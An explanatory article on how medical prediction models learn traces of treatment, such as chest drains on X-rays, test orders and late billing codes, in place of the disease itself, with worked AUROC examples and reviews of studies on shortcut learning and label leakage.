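# Models that predict a condition from traces of its treatment

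## What does it mean for a model to learn the treatment instead of the disease?

A predictive model in medicine uses a patient's data to estimate whether they have a condition or will develop it. Developers build such models from earlier patients' records, such as X-rays, laboratory results, drug orders and billing codes. Hospitals produced those records while caring for people, so much of the data dates from after someone had noticed the illness and begun treating it. A model built on this data can learn to detect the treatment instead of the illness. It then does well on archived patients but badly on patients nobody has treated yet.

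Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is the standard example. Air leaks out of the lung into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and shows up on later X-rays. If the radiologist's report on one of those X-rays still mentions the pneumothorax, the image enters the archive as an example of the disease, with the tube visible. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on such an archive. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed very often had no drain. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one.

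A score of 0.77 is well above chance, so the classifier had probably learned something about the lung as well. But it had also learned to detect whether a doctor had already treated the patient. In the archive, whether a patient has been treated mostly matches whether they have the condition. This doesn't hold in an emergency department, where a patient who walked in ten minutes ago may have the condition but hasn't been treated yet.

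### How care gets into the data

*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes an American hospital stay as two parallel tracks, a "patient trajectory" from admission to discharge and a "paper trail" that ends in a bill. Suppose a man arrives breathless, with pain on one side of the chest. The hospital admits him under a provisional diagnosis. A doctor suspects a collapsed lung, confirms it with an X-ray, and puts in a drain. More tests follow. Their results may change the diagnosis, and complications may add to it, so testing, diagnosis and treatment may repeat. At discharge, the physician writes a summary that lists the diagnoses in words. Coders read the file and translate the diagnoses into International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which software groups for payment.

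| Step | What enters the data | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Disease begins | Nothing | – |
| Symptoms | Complaints, pulse, oxygen level | The patient's body |
| Suspicion and test orders | The order, its hour, the reason given | The clinician's guess |
| Test results | The first X-ray, blood values | The patient's body |
| Diagnosis | The radiologist's report, notes | The clinician's conclusion |
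| Treatment | Drug orders, a drain in later X-rays | The clinician's response |
| Documentation | Discharge summary | The whole stay, in hindsight |
| Coding and billing | ICD codes | The summary and notes, in hindsight |

The empty first row matters because of how clinical data are collected. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that clinical practice mostly records observations rather than the disease process itself. Which observations exist, and from when, depends on what the staff decided to look for. Even an ordinary blood value is in the record because someone ordered the test or it was part of a routine.

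### Treatment, suspicion and hindsight

A treatment trace is any mark that a treatment, or the decision to treat, leaves in the data. The drain is one, and an antibiotic order is another. Lasko and colleagues use the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, where the start of antibiotics shows that the doctors already believe the patient has sepsis.

Suspicion traces record what a clinician has begun to suspect before any treatment. They are harder to spot than treatment traces because they look like ordinary measurements. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the order for a test from its result. Troponin, for instance, is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. When a doctor orders a troponin test for someone with chest pain, the order reflects the doctor's worry about a heart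 attack. A model can use that worry without using the troponin level, which describes the patient.

Wards routinely collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains. A sample from the middle of the night is therefore more likely than a morning one to mean that somebody was concerned. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that the pattern of missing laboratory values may itself encode clinical context. Images can also contain signs of a clinician's suspicion. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists the ink that dermatologists draw around a suspicious mole and the ruler they lay beside it.

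One reason to keep suspicion apart from treatment is that suspicions are often wrong. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this can mislead a model. A doctor orders a test because a grave condition seems possible, the test comes back normal, and the doctor dismisses the concern. A model that has learned from orders may still report a high risk, repeating a concern the doctor has already dismissed. Where suspicion and treatment are hard to separate in practice, the first treatment is a workable boundary. An order for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) is a suspicion trace, while an antibiotic that the doctor starts before the culture has grown anything is a treatment trace, even though it rests on the same suspicion.

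Billing codes cause problems mainly because of when they are recorded. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, imagine a patient who comes in with unspecified abdominal pain that turns out to be appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest some days later, and dies. On the first day the only diagnosis available is abdominal pain, but the finished record has codes for everything that followed, and a model given those codes will easily "predict" the death. Some of the codes in a record describe treatments, and so are treatment traces too, but others describe complications or symptoms. Any of them can mislead if it wasn't yet available when the prediction would have been made. A diabetes code from an admission three years ago is usually harmless because it was already in the record.

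American records flag conditions that were present on admission, but Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders assign this flag after they have assigned the codes, so it is available no earlier than they are. Hospitals also differ in when they code. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, the treating physician coded patients' conditions during the stay and at discharge from the unit. Whether a code counts as hindsight therefore depends on local practice, which can't be determined from the code alone.

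Whether a model can legitimately use an input depends on the prediction time, the moment at which someone will use the model, because no input may come from after that moment. Lin and colleagues give an example from fetal ultrasound, where sonographers freeze an image and then place measuring marks, called calipers, on it. A model that sorts finished images can use the calipers, but one that sorts images during the examination can't, because no one has placed them yet. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, makes a related distinction between recognising a disease that is already present and forecasting one that is not. High accuracy at recognition is not evidence of early prediction, particularly when the inputs include the laboratory values that define the disease.

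### One problem, several names

Research on this problem goes by several names that overlap but aren't synonyms, so finding it takes more than one search term. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) complain that the mixed vocabulary makes related work hard to find.

The usual word for this in medical imaging is "shortcut", meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model's builders want it to detect. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, still give the chest drain as the typical shortcut for pneumothorax. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the term more formally. A correlation in the data between the label and an input is spurious, however strong, if that input is not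 relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model has learned a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

The same survey separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those created by careless sampling. The correlation between drains and collapsed lungs is mostly of the first kind. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a larger or more carefully collected sample of hospital X-rays would still show it.

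*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds two more terms in use, Clever Hans behaviour (after a horse that seemed to understand speech but was watching people's faces) and confounders. "Confounder" is a poor term for the drain, because in causal reasoning a confounder is a common cause that makes two other things vary together, whereas the disease leads directly to the drain.

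People who work with health records tend to call this label leakage. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) defines it as the contamination of a model's inputs with information about the outcome. Some definitions stress time, and count information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. Others stress cause, and *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, includes predictors derived from the target or causally downstream of it, such as treatment decisions. The late billing code is leakage by the time-based definition. The drain is already in the image when the model receives it, so no rule about dates would exclude it, but it is leakage by the causal definition because it is downstream of the disease. It seems best to let the term cover both cases.

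Finally, hidden stratification describes the patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term for a class that contains unrecognised subgroups, which can affect how a model learns and how well it performs on each subgroup. In the archive, the single label "pneumothorax" covered people with and without drains, and nobody had marked who had one.

### How a classifier learns, and how its builders grade it

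A classifier takes in an image or a record and outputs a score, say between 0 and 1. Developers train it on many labeled examples, such as X-rays marked "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". For the large public X-ray collections, software extracted these labels from radiologists' written reports. The training procedure compares the classifier's scores with the labels, adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times. Nothing in the procedure specifies which part of the image should matter. Lasko and colleagues write that the algorithm "can't tell the difference between pathophysiologic and process-related patterns", that is, between patterns caused by the disease and those caused by how the hospital operates.

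Developers hold back a validation set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and a test set, which they leave untouched until the end and use to measure the model's performance. Careful teams, including Pedersen and colleagues, split the data by patient, so that two X-rays of the same person never end up in different sets. This guards against overfitting, in which a model has learned chance details of its training examples and performs poorly on new ones from the same source. It doesn't protect against a shortcut. The test set comes from the same archive and also contains the drains, so the same shortcut works there too.

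Grading a model takes simple arithmetic. In an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax, and the model flags every image it scores above some threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. If it flags 84 of the 100 people who have the condition, sensitivity is 84%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag. If it flags 45 of the other 900, specificity is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The model flagged 129 people in total, and 84 of them have the condition, so the value is about 65%.

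Positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 100 cases among 10,000 X-rays, the model would raise 84 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification*, which studied an outcome that occurred in 0.31% of its cohort, also warns that a model can score well on measures of how it ranks patients even when most of its alarms are false.

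AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of those ranking measures, and it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two patients with the condition score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive patient has the higher score in five of the six positive-negative pairs (all but 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

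Suppose that 80 of the 100 pneumothorax patients in the invented set have a drain and 20 do not. The model could reach its 84 hits by finding 78 of the 80 treated patients and only 6 of the 20 untreated ones. Its sensitivity would then be 97.5% among the treated and 30% among the untreated, but still 84% overall. Similarly, if both groups are compared with the same negative cases, the overall AUROC is the average of the two subgroup AUROCs, weighted by group size, so 0.95 for the treated and 0.70 for the untreated give 0.90 overall.

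### Why the untreated patients matter most

The small group in that example is the untreated subgroup, the patients who have the condition but have not yet been treated for it. These are usually the patients a detection tool is meant to find. If a patient has a chest drain, a doctor already knows about the pneumothorax, so an alarm adds little. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while treated pneumothorax is usually benign. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) sought a realistic clinical trial of their system by having it look for cases that had been missed.

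A tool that has learned to recognize the drain could put patients in the wrong order if a hospital used it to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. Patients already under treatment would tend to move up the queue, and some of those in real danger would wait behind them because the tool gave them low scores.

One exception is a tool for checking whether a lung has re-expanded after treatment, which has to work on people with drains because treated patients are the relevant group. Forecasts of how a patient will fare are a larger exception. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues observe that a patient's illness does not generally depend on what the doctor does or believes, but the outlook does, since any prognosis assumes some standard of care. A model that forecasts survival may therefore have good reason to take treatment into account. By default, it estimates survival for patients who get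 the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to treat instead needs a prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to this patient if a stated treatment were given or withheld.

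## Why does training reward traces of treatment?

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their effects. Two routes lead from a collapsed lung to an X-ray. In the direct route, air in the chest pushes the lung inward, and the lung's edge shows on the film as a faint line. In the other, someone recognizes the collapse and it is treated with a tube, which shows on the next film. An infection reaches the health record by the same two routes. It raises the patient's temperature, which a nurse writes down, and it leads a doctor to order an antibiotic.

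The disease produces the faint line directly and leads to the tube through treatment, so both carry information about the disease. Training favors whichever sign best lowers the average error over the whole archive. If most of the archived patients with the disease have already been treated, the tube alone can remove much of that error. But the tube appears only after somebody has recognized the disease. When a hospital runs the model on patients before that point, the model has only the faint line to use.

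### A rule that looks only for the drain

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. Of those 100 patients, 64 have a drain. So do 45 of the other 900, since doctors also use drains for other purposes, such as removing fluid.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

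A model that predicted pneumothorax solely from the presence of a drain would have a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 95% (855 of 900). It would flag 109 films, 64 of them correctly, giving a positive predictive value of 59%.

There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one positive and one negative film. The positive film scores higher in 64 × 855 = 54,720 of them, and another 33,660 pairs tie because the rule gives only two scores. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (54,720 + 16,830) / 90,000, or 0.795.

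The rule's sensitivity is zero for the 36 patients with an untreated pneumothorax. Its AUROC for these patients against the same 900 negatives is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, because it ties the untreated patients with the 855 undrained negatives and ranks them below the 45 drained ones.

Real classifiers do better than this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined one that had an AUROC of 0.87 overall on a test set where 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Its AUROC was still 0.77 on the cases without a drain.

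A model that uses both the lung's edge and the drain is therefore more realistic. Suppose the edge is visible on 70% of films with a pneumothorax, and something resembling it appears on 10% of films without one, whether or not there is a drain. A model that used only the edge would have an AUROC of 0.80. One that combined the edge and the drain optimally would reach 0.91, so a developer comparing test scores would choose it.

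That better-scoring model would give a 32% chance of pneumothorax for a film with a drain and no visible edge, and 23% for a film with a visible edge and no drain. Both figures are correct for the archive. In an emergency department where one patient in ten has a pneumothorax and nobody has a drain yet, the correct figure for a visible edge is 44%. The model would still output 23%, because in the archive the absence of a drain was evidence against pneumothorax. Training on a larger archive of the same kind wouldn't help, since 23% is already correct there.

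### The link that changes between training and use

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Here the shift is in how treatment depends on disease. In the archive, the probability of a drain is 0.64 for a patient with a pneumothorax and 0.05 for one without. Among patients whose conditions have not yet been recognized or treated, both probabilities are close to zero. The model will go wrong on these patients even if the disease is as common as in the archive and untreated lungs look the same.

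Treatment habits also differ between hospitals. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) imagine a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart risk. Aspirin also relieves chest pain. Hospitals differ in how readily their doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain stay the same. The paper draws these relationships as a causal diagram, marks each part that can vary with an extra node, and calls a predictor stable if its output doesn't depend on those nodes.

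Requiring stability can rule out useful predictors. In this example, if nobody recorded smoking, no ordinary prediction from aspirin, chest pain or both is stable, and the only stable estimate is the overall rate of lung cancer. The paper's own method gets around this by predicting as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use directly. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) has a similar example with beta blockers, a heart drug, in which a developer can adjust for differences in prescribing if smoking is in the data.

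The drain is a response to the pneumothorax, while aspirin in this example isn't a response to the cancer. The analysis still applies to the drain because the decision to treat varies in both cases. It assumes that someone can draw the diagram and knows which parts of it will vary.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

A random test set has about the same share of drains as the archive it came from, so the drain rule will again score about 0.795. A bigger test set would only measure that score more precisely.

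*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) shows the problem with a different shortcut. The researchers simulated ten levels of false correlation between the view from which an X-ray was taken and effusion (fluid around the lung). They trained a model at each level, then used generated images to change only the view. This changed the model's answer for 11% of images with no bias and 47% at the strongest bias. On real images, the AUROC of all ten models stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Although that range is not tiny, nobody could have identified the growing dependence on the view from these scores.

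Testing at a second hospital is a stronger check, but it works only if that hospital treats patients differently. If doctors there drain the same share of pneumothoraces and X-ray them at the same stage, the drain rule again has an AUROC of 0.795. If 80 of every 100 pneumothorax patients there have a drain, the AUROC rises to 0.875, even though the rule still misses every untreated patient. Lasko and colleagues note more generally that a model can do better on outside data when those data contain more of an easy subtype.

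They also write that when a model fails at a new site, developers often add that site's data to training. Performance recovers there, but may be nearly random again at a third site. A failure at another site is therefore more informative than a success. Neither result is much evidence of how the model performs on untreated patients unless someone has marked which films contain a drain.

### When the lung alone would be enough

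In the invented archive, the drain adds information that the lung doesn't supply. Several theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that clearer films would stop a model from using the drain, even if the lung on those films always showed whether the condition was present.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an artificial problem in which one input always equals the label. A second input, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time, but its values are ten times as large. Another 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model's accuracy was 100% in training and under 40% on the test, although using the perfect input alone would have given 100% on both.

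Training rewards traces of treatment because of how it selects among solutions that fit the data. The usual error measure keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, even after every answer is right. For a linear model, this favors the solution that separates all the examples by a set margin with the smallest weights. Because the shortcut is a large input, the model needs only a small weight on it to classify nine examples in ten correctly. The model then fits the remaining examples using noise, which amounts to memorizing them.

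With drains, the leftovers would be the films of untreated patients who have a pneumothorax and drained patients who don't, 81 out of 1,000 in the invented archive. A model could classify all 81 correctly in training without having learned to find a collapsed lung. The paper's theorem covers leftover groups smaller than a tenth of the data, but only for linear models and two classes of equal size, and the classes in an X-ray archive aren't equal in size.

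How easily a network can detect a feature also affects how much it relies on that feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They gave networks one feature that was right 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but easier to extract. When the gap in availability was large enough, the networks relied more on the less reliable feature, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. Similarly, in pictures of colored circles and squares, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape even when its color was the less reliable guide to the label.

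A drain is small but distinct, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint. The drain is probably the more available of the two, though these experiments didn't use X-rays.

Hermann and colleagues found linear models to be relatively unbiased, while Puli and colleagues get their result from a linear model. The difference may arise because Puli's data include noise inputs that a model can use for memorizing. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add group size as a further cause. In their analysis, linear networks more quickly learn features shared by the largest clusters of examples, and these features keep more influence after training, especially when examples within a cluster vary a lot. The effect persisted when they penalized large margins, so the preference for wide margins can't be the whole explanation.

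In most of the datasets, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of examples. Chest drains don't match pneumothorax that closely, so the effect may be weaker in a real archive.

### Which way the causes run

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Their test is to imagine editing the image on a computer. If the label could then have been different, the image is a cause of the label. Predicting a dermatologist's verdict from the photograph of a mole it was based on is therefore causal, since editing the photograph might well have changed the verdict. The edit wouldn't change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph means inferring a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction.

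Pneumothorax labels are hard to categorize. They come from radiologists' reports, so editing the film could change the label. But Castro and colleagues warn that a radiologist may also rely on other test results, in which case the label partly reflects information outside the image.

The causal direction determines what can shift. For anticausal tasks, the paper distinguishes prevalence shift, where the disease becomes more or less common, from manifestation shift, where the same disease appears differently in the body. Developers can often correct for prevalence shift by reweighting the examples, but they can't correct for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what has changed. Missing drains come closest to manifestation shift, if the tube counts as part of how the disease appears on film. The developer of a triage tool can make the necessary assumption, which is that the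 patients won't have drains yet.

Sorting the films by whether they show a drain makes the problem look more like one of prevalence. In the invented archive, 59% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 4% of those without one. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) approaches the problem in terms of prevalence, using training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases contain a drain.

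*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) asks when a dataset is biased, before any model is trained on it. The paper splits the image into the part that the disease causes and the part that reveals some other attribute, such as the patient's sex or the scanner. A dataset meets the paper's "no-bias" criterion if, once the disease part is known, the other part gives no further information about the label. The invented archive fails this criterion badly, because among films with a visible lung edge, the chance of pneumothorax is 91% with a drain and 23% without. Even a perfect model of that archive would reproduce the difference.

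The paper's rough test for whether a model should use such information is whether the causal pathway will still be there when the model is in use. Age passes because it helps to predict Alzheimer's disease and will go on doing so in the clinic. The drain fails the test for a triage tool but may pass it for a tool that monitors patients after treatment.

Jones and colleagues show that opposing causal diagrams can fit the same dataset equally well, even when a given method is right under only one of them. Choosing a method therefore can't be done from the data alone and requires knowing how the clinic works. Their framework deals mainly with attributes that influence the disease, its appearance or its labeling. The drain is a result of the disease, so the framework has to be extended somewhat to cover it.

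### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a model not to depend on the drain. Let X(1) be a patient's film with a drain and X(0) the same film without one, all else being equal. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the drain if f(X(1)) = f(X(0)) for practically every patient.

Nobody has both films, so the paper derives a condition that can be checked in ordinary data. If the disease causes the image, an invariant model's scores must be independent of the drain among patients with the same label. This means that treated and untreated pneumothorax patients should have the same distribution of scores, and so should drained and undrained patients without the disease. The drain rule fails this check because it flags all 64 treated patients and none of the 36 untreated ones.

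The kind of independence required of a model's scores depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. If the image causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the unwanted feature, the scores must be independent of that feature across all patients together. Training a model for the wrong kind of independence can make it more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore, as happened in an experiment with product reviews.

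If the correlation between drain and disease changes but the rest of the diagram and the prevalence stay the same, the invariant model with the lowest error in training is also guaranteed to have the lowest error of any invariant model in the new setting.

This approach has several limits when applied to treatment traces. Equal score distributions are necessary for invariance but don't prove it. The paper also assumes that the unwanted correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from how people selected the data, whereas doctors insert drains because of the disease itself. Despite that difference, an invariant model would still produce equal score distributions if doctors treated every pneumothorax alike. But they are more likely to drain a large one than a small one, so a model that looked only at the lung would give the drained group higher scores, and forcing the scores to match would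 discard real information about the lung. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms.

"The same film without a drain" is also ambiguous. It could mean the film with the drain erased, or the film of an untreated patient, whose lung might be more collapsed. A model for detecting untreated disease should give the first the same score as the original film, but quite possibly give the second a higher one.

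Finally, if the data satisfy a condition called overlap, the best invariant model is also the safest choice across all the settings the theory allows. Overlap requires the data to include people with and without the disease among both drained and undrained patients. The invented archive satisfies this because all four cells of its table are filled. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a test case that doesn't, in which every pneumothorax patient in the training data has a drain, so no film shows an untreated pneumothorax. If, in addition, none of the other patients had a drain, then "find the drain", "find the air" and any mixture of the two would fit the data equally well.

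### Underspecification

That last situation is an extreme case of underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting values.

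They distinguish this from a structural failure, where a model needs the shortcut to get the best score. Their example is the ink around suspicious moles. The doctor who drew it may have known something that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for that archive has to use the ink. The failure in the invented drain archive is also structural, because dropping the drain lowers the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.80. In a purely underspecified problem, dropping the shortcut should not lower the score on the usual test.

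The paper's hospital example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, built on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition by measuring creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have this test in a routine morning panel, so its timing and the other tests ordered with it can be suspicion traces.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five random starts for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test set, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a scale that summarizes how well a model finds cases without raising false alarms. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions.

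Two versions of the model that differed only in their random start reacted very differently, and the decisions that flipped in one were mostly for different patients or moments than those that flipped in the other. The researchers also trained a version without the time stamps, and it did just as well on the ordinary test, so the model did not need them to do well there.

D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall may reflect the loss of real information about the patient, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted blood tests had medical content too. That loss can't easily explain why two versions with the same design and training data reacted so differently. A hospital that checks one trained version for dependence on such traces would need to check again after retraining, even if the data and the test score stayed the same.

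## How far do medical image models rely on drains, pacemakers and other marks of care?

Most measurements of this problem in medical images concern chest drains. Researchers compare a pneumothorax model's AUROC for patients with a drain and for patients without one. The largest reported gap is 0.17, and one study found no gap. The results vary partly because the models differ, and partly because researchers differ in which films without pneumothorax they compare each group with.

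### Drains in two public archives

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used NIH-CXR14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. It holds 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. They tested a network that another researcher had trained on this collection, and a radiologist marked which pneumothorax films in the test set showed a drain. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

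Positive predictive value differed even more, at 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Much of that difference probably arose because 80% of the pneumothorax films showed drains, so treated cases outnumbered untreated ones four to one. If both figures count the same false alarms, a model that detected both groups equally well would have had a value of about 0.69 for untreated cases. On the same assumption, the actual value of 0.60 means that the model was about one and a half times as likely to detect a treated case as an untreated one.

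Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with new networks and a second archive, CheXpert, which has 224,314 X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging taught themselves to recognize drains. They labeled X-rays independently, discussed their disagreements, and continued until they had 300 pneumothorax X-rays with a drain.

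The researchers trained networks on between 4,000 and 24,000 CheXpert films, half of them with a pneumothorax, and drew each training set three times to see how much the results varied. They then built three test sets of 600 films, each with 300 films that had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain and 300 that showed a pneumothorax. All of the pneumothorax films had a drain in one test set, half had one in another, and none had one in the third.

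With the largest training set, the average AUROC on CheXpert was 0.85 with drains, 0.77 without and 0.81 for the mixture. On NIH films, the same networks scored 0.81, 0.66 and 0.74. More training data improved performance but only slightly narrowed the gap between the scores with and without drains. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 films, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on NIH films.

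A program that only looked for drains would have scored 1.0 on the treated cases in this test and 0.5 on the untreated ones, because no negative film had a drain. The networks' scores were far from these, so they must have also learned a good deal about the lung. The replication on NIH films is not fully independent, because Oakden-Rayner supplied the drain labels for them.

### Models trained on X-rays and their reports

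CLIP-based models train on pairs of images and texts, in this case X-rays and radiologists' reports, until each image and its text have similar internal representations. They can then classify an X-ray without training on labeled examples of the disease. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. The researchers compared each X-ray with two short phrases, one naming the disease and one describing an X-ray with no findings, and converted the two similarities into a probability.

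The drain comparison used the NIH test set and the adjusted area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarizes the share of a model's alarms that are correct as the model finds more of the cases. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on films with drains.

The exception was a model called CXR-CLIP. On another collection, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A model that can't detect the disease has little performance to lose when the drains are gone, so this result isn't evidence that CXR-CLIP had learned to ignore them.

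In August 2026 Pedersen and colleagues looked more closely at MedCLIP, one of the better models of the six. They left its image network unchanged and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on its output, using the NIH labels. The final probe had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of only 0.028.

They also attached 16 probes to earlier stages of the network to see where its confidence builds up. They defined confidence as the distance between a probe's output and 0.5. Confidence stayed low for all films until the 13th stage. After that it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with a pneumothorax, whether or not they had a drain. For films without a pneumothorax it stayed below 0.25, but it was higher for those with a drain than for those without.

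Boland and colleagues had earlier trained networks on images with an artificial red square as the shortcut, and had also seen confidence jump in the later stages. Pedersen and colleagues take the similar pattern in MedCLIP as a sign that it uses drains. This is fairly weak evidence, because the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local shape, and a network that had learned only the lung might well show the same late rise. The confidence measure also doesn't show which answer the probe favors. If a patient has a drain and no pneumothorax, high confidence could mean that the probe correctly rules out a pneumothorax or that it wrongly detects one.

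The drain labels are another weakness. People had marked drains only on films with a pneumothorax. For the other films, the study used labels from a network that Sourget and colleagues had trained to detect drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked through the images and found some where this network had missed a visible drain. Three of the five problem images they print show this error, but they chose those five for being odd, so the proportion can't be used as an error rate.

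The counts in the test set suggest errors in the opposite direction as well. Of the 22,931 films without a pneumothorax, 10,494 (46%) are labeled as showing a chest drain. That seems very high, even for a hospital with many seriously ill patients, and the labeling network may have labeled other tubes and lines as drains. If the labels are correct, the drain is a poor shortcut, because predicting pneumothorax from the drain label alone would give an AUROC of 0.59 on this test set.

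### A commercial model with no gap

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) provide the main counterexample in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product that scores a chest X-ray for 124 findings, including the presence of a drain. The test set had 2,557 X-ray studies, somewhat more than half from an Australian radiology company and the rest from MIMIC-CXR. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images, the clinical reports and any CT reports. These labels are much better than those that software extracts from written reports.

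The researchers separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the heart and other structures in the middle of the chest shift toward the opposite side. They treated an AUROC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant.

For simple pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.981 on the whole test set and 0.986 on patients without a drain, a difference of 0.005 (confidence interval −0.002 to 0.011). For tension pneumothorax, it was 0.997 and 0.998, respectively. The number of cases is modest, with no drain in 65 of 166 simple pneumothoraces and 39 of 49 tension pneumothoraces.

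Annalise.ai, the company that makes the product, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it or were seconded to it. One of those nine was also among the three radiologists who set the correct answers. Oakden-Rayner, who had led the study that found the 0.17 gap, was one of the two authors with no interest to declare. The paper notes that the test data came from the same population as the training data and calls for external validation.

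### How subgroup scores combine

When a study compares both groups of patients with the same negative films, the overall AUROC is the average of the two subgroup AUROCs, weighted by group size. Counting pairs shows why. Suppose there are T treated patients with a pneumothorax, U untreated ones and N negatives. The treated patients form T × N pairs with the negatives, and the model ranks a share A_T of those pairs correctly, where A_T is the AUROC for the treated. The untreated patients form U × N pairs, of which it ranks a share A_U correctly. Ties count as half throughout. Dividing all the correct pairs by all the pairs gives

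overall AUROC = (T × A_T + U × A_U) / (T + U).

N cancels, so the number of negatives doesn't matter.

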